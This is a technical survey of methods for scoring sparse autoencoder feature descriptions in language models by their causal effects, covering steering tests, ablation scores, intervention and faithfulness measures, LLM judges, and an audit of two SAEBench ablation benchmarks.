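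They found that choosing features by output score improves steering. Without selection, 20-token continuations contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Using only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Selecting features only for being in late layers gave about 0.8, so the output score adds information beyond a feature's position in the model. Some of the improvement comes from the test's design, because it counts tokens from the same list that defines the output score.

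AxBench is a more independent check because a judge rates whole answers. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The reported improvement of two to three times is relative to AxBench's own, lower results for SAEs. Compared with the unfiltered features in the same experiment, the improvement is 1.9 times in layer 20 and 1.2 times in layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

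Selecting features by token confidence seems to work even better than selecting them by output score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports an average improvement of 52.5%, although its average scores for the three models imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. Both methods choose features by changing them and looking at the output, and neither requires information about what activates them.

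### Features that correlate with an answer

Researchers also look for useful features without using descriptions, by finding features whose activation correlates with some behavior. This method can still mislead, but it is closer to a causal test than an auto-interpretability score is, because it takes the model's output into account.

Suppose two coordinates of a model's activations are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly across ordinary texts, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses this example to argue that, in general, observing activations and outputs isn't enough to determine what an intervention will do. This resembles the argument from the severed connection, but it doesn't require editing the network.

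Their alternative is to calculate from the model itself how sensitive the output is to a small change. If $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ the change that researchers make and $F(H)$ the output, the estimated effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

where $\nabla F$ is the gradient, the slope of the output in every direction. It takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

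Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming a country's language and adding numbers. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, while a linear fit between activation and output did so in only 17–35%. The linear fit did worse than chance partly because it used only activations at the last token. It predicted no change for features active only at earlier tokens, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

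The gradient was also better for choosing features. In 28 comparisons, the researchers steered with every candidate feature for a task, at a strength equal to the feature's highest observed activation. Ranking by gradient had put the most effective feature first in 16 comparisons, compared with 3 for the statistic used to select the candidates and 1 for the linear fit. At five times that strength, the gradient estimate was usually far off too, so strong interventions still have to be tested directly.

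### Portuguese features that don't produce Portuguese

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) measures detection and steering for the same features. AI agents built on ten recent models each had to find the feature that best represents a given concept, out of 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They could write test texts and see which features were active. The researchers then measured how well the chosen feature separated new texts about the concept from near misses and unrelated texts, with 100 for perfect separation and 0 for guessing. To measure steering, they had GPT-4o rate how strongly the concept appeared in Gemma's steered answers, compared with unsteered answers or answers steered in a random direction.

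One task was to find a feature for text written in Portuguese:

| Feature chosen by | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (also the experts' choice) | 100.0 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7 | 0.0 |

Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna also chose features that were active on some Portuguese text but did not steer the model toward Portuguese. When the model was asked to introduce itself, it began with "Olá!" if steered with Sol's feature and "Hello!" if steered with Luna's.

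Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that features that detect well often fail to give control. The Portuguese features are a poor example, because those that failed to steer were also poor detectors. Opus 5's feature was more active on an English translation than on the Portuguese original. Luna's was strongly active on a passage about Sunday mornings and inactive on a request to book a restaurant table. Among the four features in the table, the ones that steered were also the good detectors. Strength of activation predicted steering less well. On Portuguese text, Sol's feature had an average rank of 643 among all features in the dictionary, compared with 13 for the experts' feature, yet Sol's steered slightly better.

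The real estate task is a better example of the gap. The experts' feature separated property listings perfectly from other texts but scored only 39 for steering, while a feature that separated them less well scored 90. The comparison is not quite fair to the experts' feature, since the researchers tuned the steering strength only for the agents' choices. The steering score also does not account for damage to the text, and 32.5% of the answers produced with the feature that scored 90 were incoherent or otherwise unusable.

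Across all 20 tasks, the experts' features averaged 98.9 for detection and 57.8 for steering. The best agent averages were 92.9 for detection and 31.5 for steering. Features that detect a concept almost perfectly can differ a lot in how well they steer a model toward it.

### Recognizing and producing

Steering may be too strict a test of whether a feature matters. A model has to recognize many things it doesn't need to mention, and a feature may help it recognize something without causing it to produce that thing. For instance, later layers might use a feature that detects Portuguese only to interpret an ambiguous word.

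When Arad and colleagues amplified a feature that detects "primary", the model wrote "school", as though it had just read "primary". The feature scored badly at producing its own concept, but the model apparently used it to decide what should come next. Someone who knew what the feature detects could have guessed this effect, but a steering test that checks only for the detected concept would count it as a failure.

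Hoang and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they removed features on texts where those features were active. Their test with made-up rules was one of 12 combinations of task and SAE design. In all 12, ablating the features that were active on nearly all examples lowered accuracy more than the random comparisons did on average, with drops of 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. The model relied on these sets of features, but hardly any individual feature had a consistent effect across contexts, so most would be poor tools for controlling its behavior on their own.

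A concept may also be spread over several features, so steering with one of them produces only part of the effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best way to steer, and that related features pointing in a similar direction often worked about as well. A weak result for one feature may therefore reflect how the SAE divided up the concept more than whether the model uses it.

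These are good reasons not to treat failed steering as proof that a feature has no effect. But calling a feature a detector doesn't show that the model uses what it detects, since a feature in the behavioral null-space would also be active on Portuguese and fail to steer. The detector explanation is also less convincing for Portuguese than for "primary", because a model that has just read Portuguese will often continue in Portuguese. If later layers used the feature to identify the language, amplifying it should at least sometimes change the language of the answer.

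Ablation could show whether a model uses a feature that detects Portuguese. Researchers could remove the feature while the model reads Portuguese and check whether this harms next-word prediction more than removing an equally active feature of similar size. They would also need to ablate related features together, in case one makes up for the loss of another. Tan and colleagues measured activation and steering but did not ablate features, so their results can't show whether the features that failed to steer the model help it read Portuguese.

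## Scores that measure causal effect, and how they fail

Several groups have proposed scores based on how a model's output changes when researchers change a feature. A language model usually still judges the feature's description, but it compares the description with the effects of steering instead of the passages that activate the feature. These scores can catch a description that is right about what activates a feature but wrong about how the feature affects the output. They also have some of the same problems as activation-based scores, including comparisons that are too easy and an advantage for features tied to a single word.

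### Putting predicted activations back into the model

The first such score is as old as automated descriptions. In 2023, OpenAI tried an ablation score alongside simulation. The researchers run the model again with the judge's predicted activations in place of the neuron's real ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, give the formula:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

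Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the list of predicted activations for neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. If replacing the neuron's activations with the predicted ones shifts the output by 0.004, and replacing them with the average shifts it by 0.010, the score is $1 - 0.004/0.010 = 0.6$. A description that does no better than the average scores 0.

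An error in the predicted activations lowers this score only if it changes the output. The score would be undefined for a neuron with severed outgoing connections, because both divergences would be zero. But the description still only has to predict when the neuron is active. "Activates on periods" could score 1 whatever effect the neuron has on the output, so OpenAI could try this score and still say that its method did not explain downstream effects.

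The score also took a lot of compute. Atkinson and Feucht write that OpenAI mostly relied on the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which it considered a reasonable proxy. They later say that ablation scoring was proposed but not used, although the credits of OpenAI's paper list final experiments with it.

### The intervention score

After Huang and colleagues showed that OpenAI's descriptions were poor guides to causal effect, Paulo and colleagues proposed an intervention score, which tests a description of the effect itself:

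1. They sample 40 passages that activate the feature, spread evenly over five levels of activation, and cut each one off at the first token that activates it.
2. For ten of the passages, they steer with the feature and list the tokens whose probabilities rise most. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, summarizes these lists in a few words, such as "numbers".
3. For each of the other 30, the model writes up to eight more tokens with steering and up to eight without.
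4. The judge, also Llama 3.1 8B, calculates how probable the description is after each of the two texts, as the ending of a sentence that begins "The above passage contains an amplified amount of".

The score is the average difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\log p(z \mid i)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\log p(z \mid g)\right]\Big]$$

where $z$ is the description, $i$ is text written with steering and $g$ is text written without it. Suppose the description has a log-probability of -26 after the ordinary text and -20 after the steered text. The score is then 6, which means that steering made the description about 400 times more probable ($e^6 \approx 403$). The subtraction matters because "numbers" is a more likely phrase than "eighteenth-century naval law" after almost any text.

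Because the effects of very strong steering are trivial to describe, Paulo and colleagues compare features only at equal strength. They define strength as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without steering, $p$, and with it, $p_I$:

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_t p(t \mid x) \log \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p_I(t \mid x)}\right]$$

If a model gives two next tokens a probability of 0.5 each and steering changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.22. A change to 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.51. For each feature, a search adjusts the steering strength until the divergence is within about 10% of a chosen target.

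### Random directions and shuffled descriptions

Paulo and colleagues compared the score against two baselines. One was an SAE with 131,072 random directions, and the other gave each real feature a description written for a different feature. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, real features with their own descriptions scored higher than both. The gap between real and random features grew with stronger steering, so at these strengths, steering in an arbitrary direction was not enough to produce an effect the explainer could describe.

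Beating a random SAE is a fairly easy test, however. Random SAEs also did badly on the activation-based scores in the same study, with medians of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for trained ones. A language model with random weights would be a harder test, because its features can score as well on fuzzing as those of a trained model, but neither of the two baselines is such a model. The intervention score may distinguish random models from trained ones better than fuzzing does, since Bricken and colleagues found that descriptions of a shuffled network's features predicted promoted tokens no better than guessing.

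The slight negative correlation between intervention and fuzzing scores also comes from layer 32. Features whose activations were harder to describe tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe. But the fuzzing score tested a description written from the feature's activating passages, while the intervention score tested one written from its effects, so the correlation doesn't show that a good description of a feature's activations predicts its effects badly.

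In early layers nearly all intervention scores were low, so there was little variation to correlate with anything. The scores were probably low because later layers transform the change made by steering so much that no simple theme is left in the next eight tokens. Small effects can't be the whole explanation, because the steering was adjusted to give every feature the same overall effect. The correlation was also weak in layer 41, close to the output, and Paulo and colleagues have no clear explanation for that.

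### Picking the steered text out of three

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) turn the comparison into a multiple-choice question. They give the model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and let it write up to 25 tokens while they hold one feature at a fixed value. They repeat this for four values, two positive and two negative, chosen to give KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5, which produces 12 short texts. They make two more sets of 12 by steering with two other randomly chosen features. The judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the description and all three sets and chooses the set that matches. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

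All three sets come from a steered model, so the judge can't succeed just by spotting the strangest text. The intervention score lacks this control, since it compares steered text with ordinary text.

The researchers compared descriptions written from three kinds of evidence: the passages that most activate the feature, the tokens its direction favors according to the logit lens, and the tokens whose scores change most when they amplify the feature. These are the percentages of features for which the judge chose correctly:

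| Features | Activating passages | Logit lens | Changed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP output | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP output | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

The 95% margins are two to three points. Evidence about outputs clearly helps in Gemma but makes no measurable difference for GPT-2's residual stream. Even the best result in the table, 0.565, is modest. If the judge recognized the right set for a share $k$ of features and guessed for the rest, then $k + (1 - k)/3 = 0.565$, so $k$ is about 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.24 for Gemma descriptions written from activating passages.

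Combining input and output evidence usually produced the best descriptions. For example, one feature was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it made the model mention war. This combination suggests that the feature helps the model produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither kind of evidence would have shown alone.

The test has the same weakness as detection with random passages. Two features chosen at random are rarely related to finance, so "money" would identify the steered text nearly as well as "penalties for late payment". Features with similar directions would be harder alternatives, just as similar passages are harder negatives. For a single feature, the test also gives only a pass or a fail, and one bad description in three will pass by luck. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the test is noisy and average over thousands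 of features to compensate.

### Faithfulness

A different measure comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a set of four tests for feature descriptions. Their test of causal effect, which they call faithfulness, asks how often steered text expresses the described concept. The model continues random passages while the researchers multiply the feature's activation by several factors, some of them negative. A judge rates each continuation. If $R$ lists the share of continuations that express the concept at each factor, and $R_0$ is the share with the feature set to zero, then

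$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(\max(R) - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

Suppose the concept appears in 4% of continuations with the feature off and in 20% at the most effective strength. Faithfulness is then $0.16 / 0.96 \approx 0.17$.

That is the typical average for SAE features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.01 for neurons in the same layer. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Puri and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation on the current passage but scaled SAE features from the highest activation they had observed. Multiplying an activation that is close to zero changes very little. Neurons did much better in Shone and Dunlap's steering tests, which added the neurons' output vectors at a chosen strength.

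Clarity measures how well text written from a description activates the feature. When Puri and colleagues replaced a small explainer, Llama 3.2 3B, with GPT-4o, clarity rose from 0.51 to 0.61, but faithfulness rose only from 0.15 to 0.17. Adding 20 worked examples to the explainer's prompt raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61 and left faithfulness at 0.16 or 0.17. Changing the evidence had a larger effect on faithfulness. Descriptions based on the tokens a feature promotes had a faithfulness of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for descriptions based on activating text, but their clarity was lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.57. Even a better explainer seems to need different evidence, not just more of the same, to describe what a feature does.

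The faithfulness score uses only the steering strength that gives the best result, so chance variation can raise it. This matters less for rare concepts, which seldom appear by chance. More seriously, the test doesn't measure whether the steered text is grammatical or makes sense, and it can't detect a feature that suppresses a concept. Puri and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

### The Output score

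The Output score of Liu and colleagues doesn't require the model to write anything. Their agent amplifies a feature on text that activates it and records which next-token scores rise and fall. A judge then marks the tokens that fit the description:

$$S_{\text{out}} = \text{Coverage} - \text{Penalty}$$

Coverage is the share of the total rise that comes from matching tokens. Penalty is the total fall in matching tokens divided by the total rise. Suppose amplifying the cat feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "whiskers" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1.5. The description "affectionate words" scores $5/6 \approx 0.83$. "Adjectives for animals" also covers "cute" and "lovely", but it wrongly includes "fierce", so it scores $0.83 - 0.25 = 0.58$. Both would pass the threshold of 0.5.

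On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, the agent's descriptions averaged 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for descriptions written with the changed-token method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. But the agent could repeatedly revise its descriptions against this score, while the older method writes one description without feedback. The agent also used about 157 times as many language-model tokens per feature. Extra computing doesn't explain the whole improvement, since a general coding agent with the same pass marks and over 17 times the new agent's token use reached only 54.8%, though it was tested on just 25 features.

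The agent's own language model judged the descriptions. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the judging, it made the same pass-or-fail decision 87.1% of the time. They compared their rating of the link between input and output with human ratings, but did not do the same for the Output score.

### An explainer trained on activations

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training an explainer to describe activations makes it worse at describing effects, as one might expect. The researchers insert the feature's direction into the explainer's own activations, at a placeholder in the prompt, and train the explainer to put the direction into words without reading any passages.

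The explainer first learns from existing descriptions on Neuronpedia. It then writes several candidate descriptions for each new feature, and another model writes sample texts to fit each candidate. A candidate's score is the highest feature activation that any of its texts produces in the target model. Two rounds of preference training then make the explainer more likely to write high-scoring candidates and less likely to write plausible but lower-scoring ones. No step rewards the explainer for predicting what the feature does to the output.

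He and colleagues nevertheless report better results on the three-way output test in five of six settings:

| Model and layer tested | Best earlier description | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first | 63.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second | 64.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first | 71.7 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, first | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, second | 40.0 | 38.3 |

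The rounding suggests that each setting had about 300 features, which would give each figure a margin of error of roughly five points. If so, the gains for Gemma 2 9B are fairly convincing, but the others could be noise.

The gains may come partly from the explainer's input. The explainer reads the feature's decoder direction, which is the same vector that steering adds to the model. This input provides evidence about the feature's effect, even though the explainer's reward depends only on activation. Access to the vector can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier method that also reads it scored lower in all six settings.

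The reward may also encourage shallow descriptions. A candidate description needs to produce only one text that strongly activates the feature, and the surest way to do that is to name the exact words that trigger it. For one feature, the trained explainer named the Dart programming language and listed "dart:core", "package:flutter/foundation.dart", "Zone", "async" and "Future". A text built from these terms produced an activation of 135.5, above the listed maximum of 80.6. Neuronpedia's vaguer description, about coding syntax and web development, led to a text that didn't activate the feature at all. The trained explainer's description is clearly better for triggering the feature, but this result doesn't show that it covers everything the feature responds to.

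### Too much steering

Steering too hard is the most obvious way to get a misleading causal score. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues raised their KL targets to 0.5 and 1 for 800 features, the scores stayed about the same but the text degenerated further, so they kept the lower targets. A judge can evidently still match a description to text that the model would never normally write.

Matching the KL divergence only partly solves the problem, because it controls the change in the output but not the change in the activations. Suppose one feature reaches a divergence of 0.25 at half its usual peak activation, and another reaches it only at 30 times its peak. Both go into the comparison at equal strength, although the second feature's effect occurs far outside the range of ordinary text. A feature with almost no influence can therefore get a high score if strong enough steering produces a recognizable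 theme.

Researchers can guard against this by reporting how strongly they had to steer the feature, as a multiple of its highest observed activation. Puri and colleagues already express steering strength this way for SAE features, but their formula keeps only the best result, so a feature that works at its normal peak gets the same score as one that works only at the largest multiple.

Fixing the activation shows how much the feature changes the output, which an intervention score alone can't measure. Fixing the KL divergence instead shows how well a description fits a change of a given size.

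### What ablation and promotion miss

Ablation keeps the model's activations closer to those that ordinary text produces, since an SAE feature is at zero most of the time. But it misses features whose effects other features can replace, as in the earlier example where two features each support the same output. If a neuron's effect could be replaced in the same way, both of the divergences that OpenAI's ablation score compares would be tiny, and dividing one by the other would mostly amplify noise.

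The replacement value matters too. Zero is normal for an SAE feature but may be unusual for a neuron, and OpenAI's formula uses the average. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, replace a component with the constant that does the least damage on average. They report that this is better than earlier methods at finding the components that matter for factual recall.

Steering-based scores fail differently, because most of them measure whether a concept becomes more common and can therefore miss features that suppress one. For example, a feature that suppresses profanity would have a faithfulness of zero if the model seldom swears anyway. It would score higher if steering with a negative factor made the model swear, but that score would wrongly indicate that the feature promotes profanity. The three-way test also uses negative values, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues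 don't distinguish between promoted and suppressed concepts.

Features whose effects depend on context are even harder to score. For example, if a feature helps the model copy earlier words, the judge would find no common theme in the steered texts. Methods that describe features by the tokens they promote also work poorly for features that are hard to put into words, such as one that tracks position in a text.

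### One promoted word

Causal scores can favor shallow features, just as activation-based scores do. Suppose a feature only makes the word "vegetables" more likely, and its description is "the word 'vegetables'". At a moderate steering strength, the word appears in many of the steered texts, so the intervention score is high. The judge easily picks the right set of three, faithfulness approaches 1 as steering increases, and Coverage is close to 1 because nearly all of the increase in probability falls on one token. A feature that makes the model more cautious in its claims might matter far more but score lower on every test, because a judge would have to notice a change in tone across a few short texts.

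This may partly explain why Paulo and colleagues found higher intervention scores in later layers. They attribute the rise to those layers being closer to the output. Late features also tend to promote particular tokens, as Liu and Deng found, and those effects are the easiest to describe.

Token entropy could also be a partial check here, if it is measured over the tokens a feature promotes instead of the tokens that activate it. It would be near zero for "vegetables" and higher for a feature with a broad effect. As with activations, high entropy would be informative only if the description also predicted the effect.

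### A judge is still involved

All of these scores except OpenAI's require a language model to judge whether some text or tokens fit a description. Different judges usually agree on clear cases but often disagree on borderline ones. Puri and colleagues had several models rate whether passages expressed a concept, then compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini agreed on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as unrelated and 79% of the clear matches, but only 45% of the partial matches. Boggust and colleagues, who reuse the four FADE measures, drop partial matches before they calculate faithfulness. This makes the ratings more reliable, but it also means that weak or indirect effects don't count toward the score.

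Human judges are not clearly better than a language model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave three graduate students the three-way test for 100 features, and a statistical comparison favored the language model over the students. When six students rated descriptions instead, those based on promoted tokens did slightly worse on effects than expected from the automated test. The researchers think people have trouble noticing small changes across many texts.

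### Two ablation benchmarks that failed an audit

SAEBench includes two causal measures that don't use a language-model judge. Both involve training probes, as in sparse probing, and checking how ablating features affects the probes. Chanin audited both measures in 2026 and advises against using either.

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then ablates the features whose removal most reduces one probe's accuracy and compares that drop with the drop in the other probes' accuracy. If ablation lowers the accuracy of the "nurse" probe by 0.35 and that of the other probes by 0.02, the score is the difference, 0.33. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) uses a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data where every doctor is male. It ablates the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias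 disappears.

Chanin ran three checks:

- **Repeatability.** With five random seeds on the same SAE, TPP scores with 50 features ablated averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two single scores had to differ by 0.083 to be reliably different, which is nearly as much as the average itself.
- **Training.** TPP scores fell as training went on for every SAE tested when 50 or more features were ablated. SCR fell for two of four SAEs even at its standard setting of ten.
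- **Known features.** On artificial data, TPP at its standard setting had a rank correlation of -0.03 with how well an SAE had recovered the true features. For SCR the correlation was 0.65 with ten features ablated and -0.64 with 500.

SCR also ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because a perfect dictionary needs only one feature for the unwanted concept. Ablating the ten most associated features would then also remove nine others that may have nothing to do with the bias. An SAE that spreads the concept over ten features would lose only features for that concept. This would also explain why the ranking got worse as more features were ablated, though Chanin doesn't test this explanation.

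The audit doesn't discredit causal tests in general. TPP and SCR score whole dictionaries, and they measure effects on probes that researchers added, not on what the model writes. RAVEL, which changes the model's answers, was among the most repeatable measures in the same audit, although partly random dictionaries can pass it. The failures show that a score isn't valid just because it uses ablation. A causal score needs the same checks against noise and known answers as any other score.

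### A combined report for one feature

Since each score has its own blind spot, a researcher could report several results for a feature instead of a single number. Take an invented feature with the description "active on missed payments; makes words about penalties more likely". A combined report might look like this:

| Test | Invented result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hard negatives | 0.86 | 0.98 on random passages |
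| Margin over a null model | 0.22 | Median of 0.64 in a random network |
| Abstraction: same meaning, new words | Active on 17 of 20 texts | 0 or 1 for a one-word feature |
| Abstraction: same words, new meaning | Inactive on 16 of 20 texts | 0 or 1 for a one-word feature |
| Effect at its highest ordinary activation | KL divergence of 0.20 | 0.03 for a control feature |
| Description predicts the effect | Judge right in 15 of 20 trials | About 7 by guessing |

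The hard negatives are passages about payments that don't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues suggested using features with similar directions to find such passages, and Delisle and Tan tried this. The comparison with a random network follows Heap and colleagues. Ideally, the random features would have a similar token entropy, because single-word features can raise a random network's scores above those of a trained one.

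To test abstraction, the researcher would rewrite or translate texts about missed payments, then write others that use the same words with a different meaning, such as "she missed him and made a payment". This second group is similar to Liu and colleagues' near misses. The KL divergence comes from Paulo and colleagues, but here the researcher fixes the activation and measures the divergence, while they do the reverse. The control is a feature of similar size that is active at the same position, as in the ablations by Liu and Deng. For the last row, the researcher would repeat the three-way test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues with 20 sets of prompts. The test would be stricter if the alternatives were features with similar directions.

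Each kind of misleading feature would stand out in a different row. The description "the word 'bank'" would fail on hard negatives if the feature responds only to the financial sense. A feature for the ampersand in a random network would do well on hard negatives but fail on abstraction. The feature whose connection was severed would have a KL divergence of zero. The description "cats" would do badly in the last row, although the cat feature has a clear effect.

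Averaging the rows would hide all of this. A feature with perfect activation and abstraction results but no effect could score higher than one that does reasonably well on everything. Puri and colleagues make a similar case for separate measures, and FADE is the closest existing combination. Besides clarity and faithfulness, it tests whether strong activations come with the described concept and whether they come with anything else, but it has no null model or test of abstraction. Liu and colleagues require a description to pass tests of input, output and the link between them, also without a null model. No one appears to have tested the full combination, so nobody knows how often the rows would give conflicting results or what thresholds would be sensible.

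The report would also miss features that matter only together, unless the researcher repeated the last two tests on the whole group.
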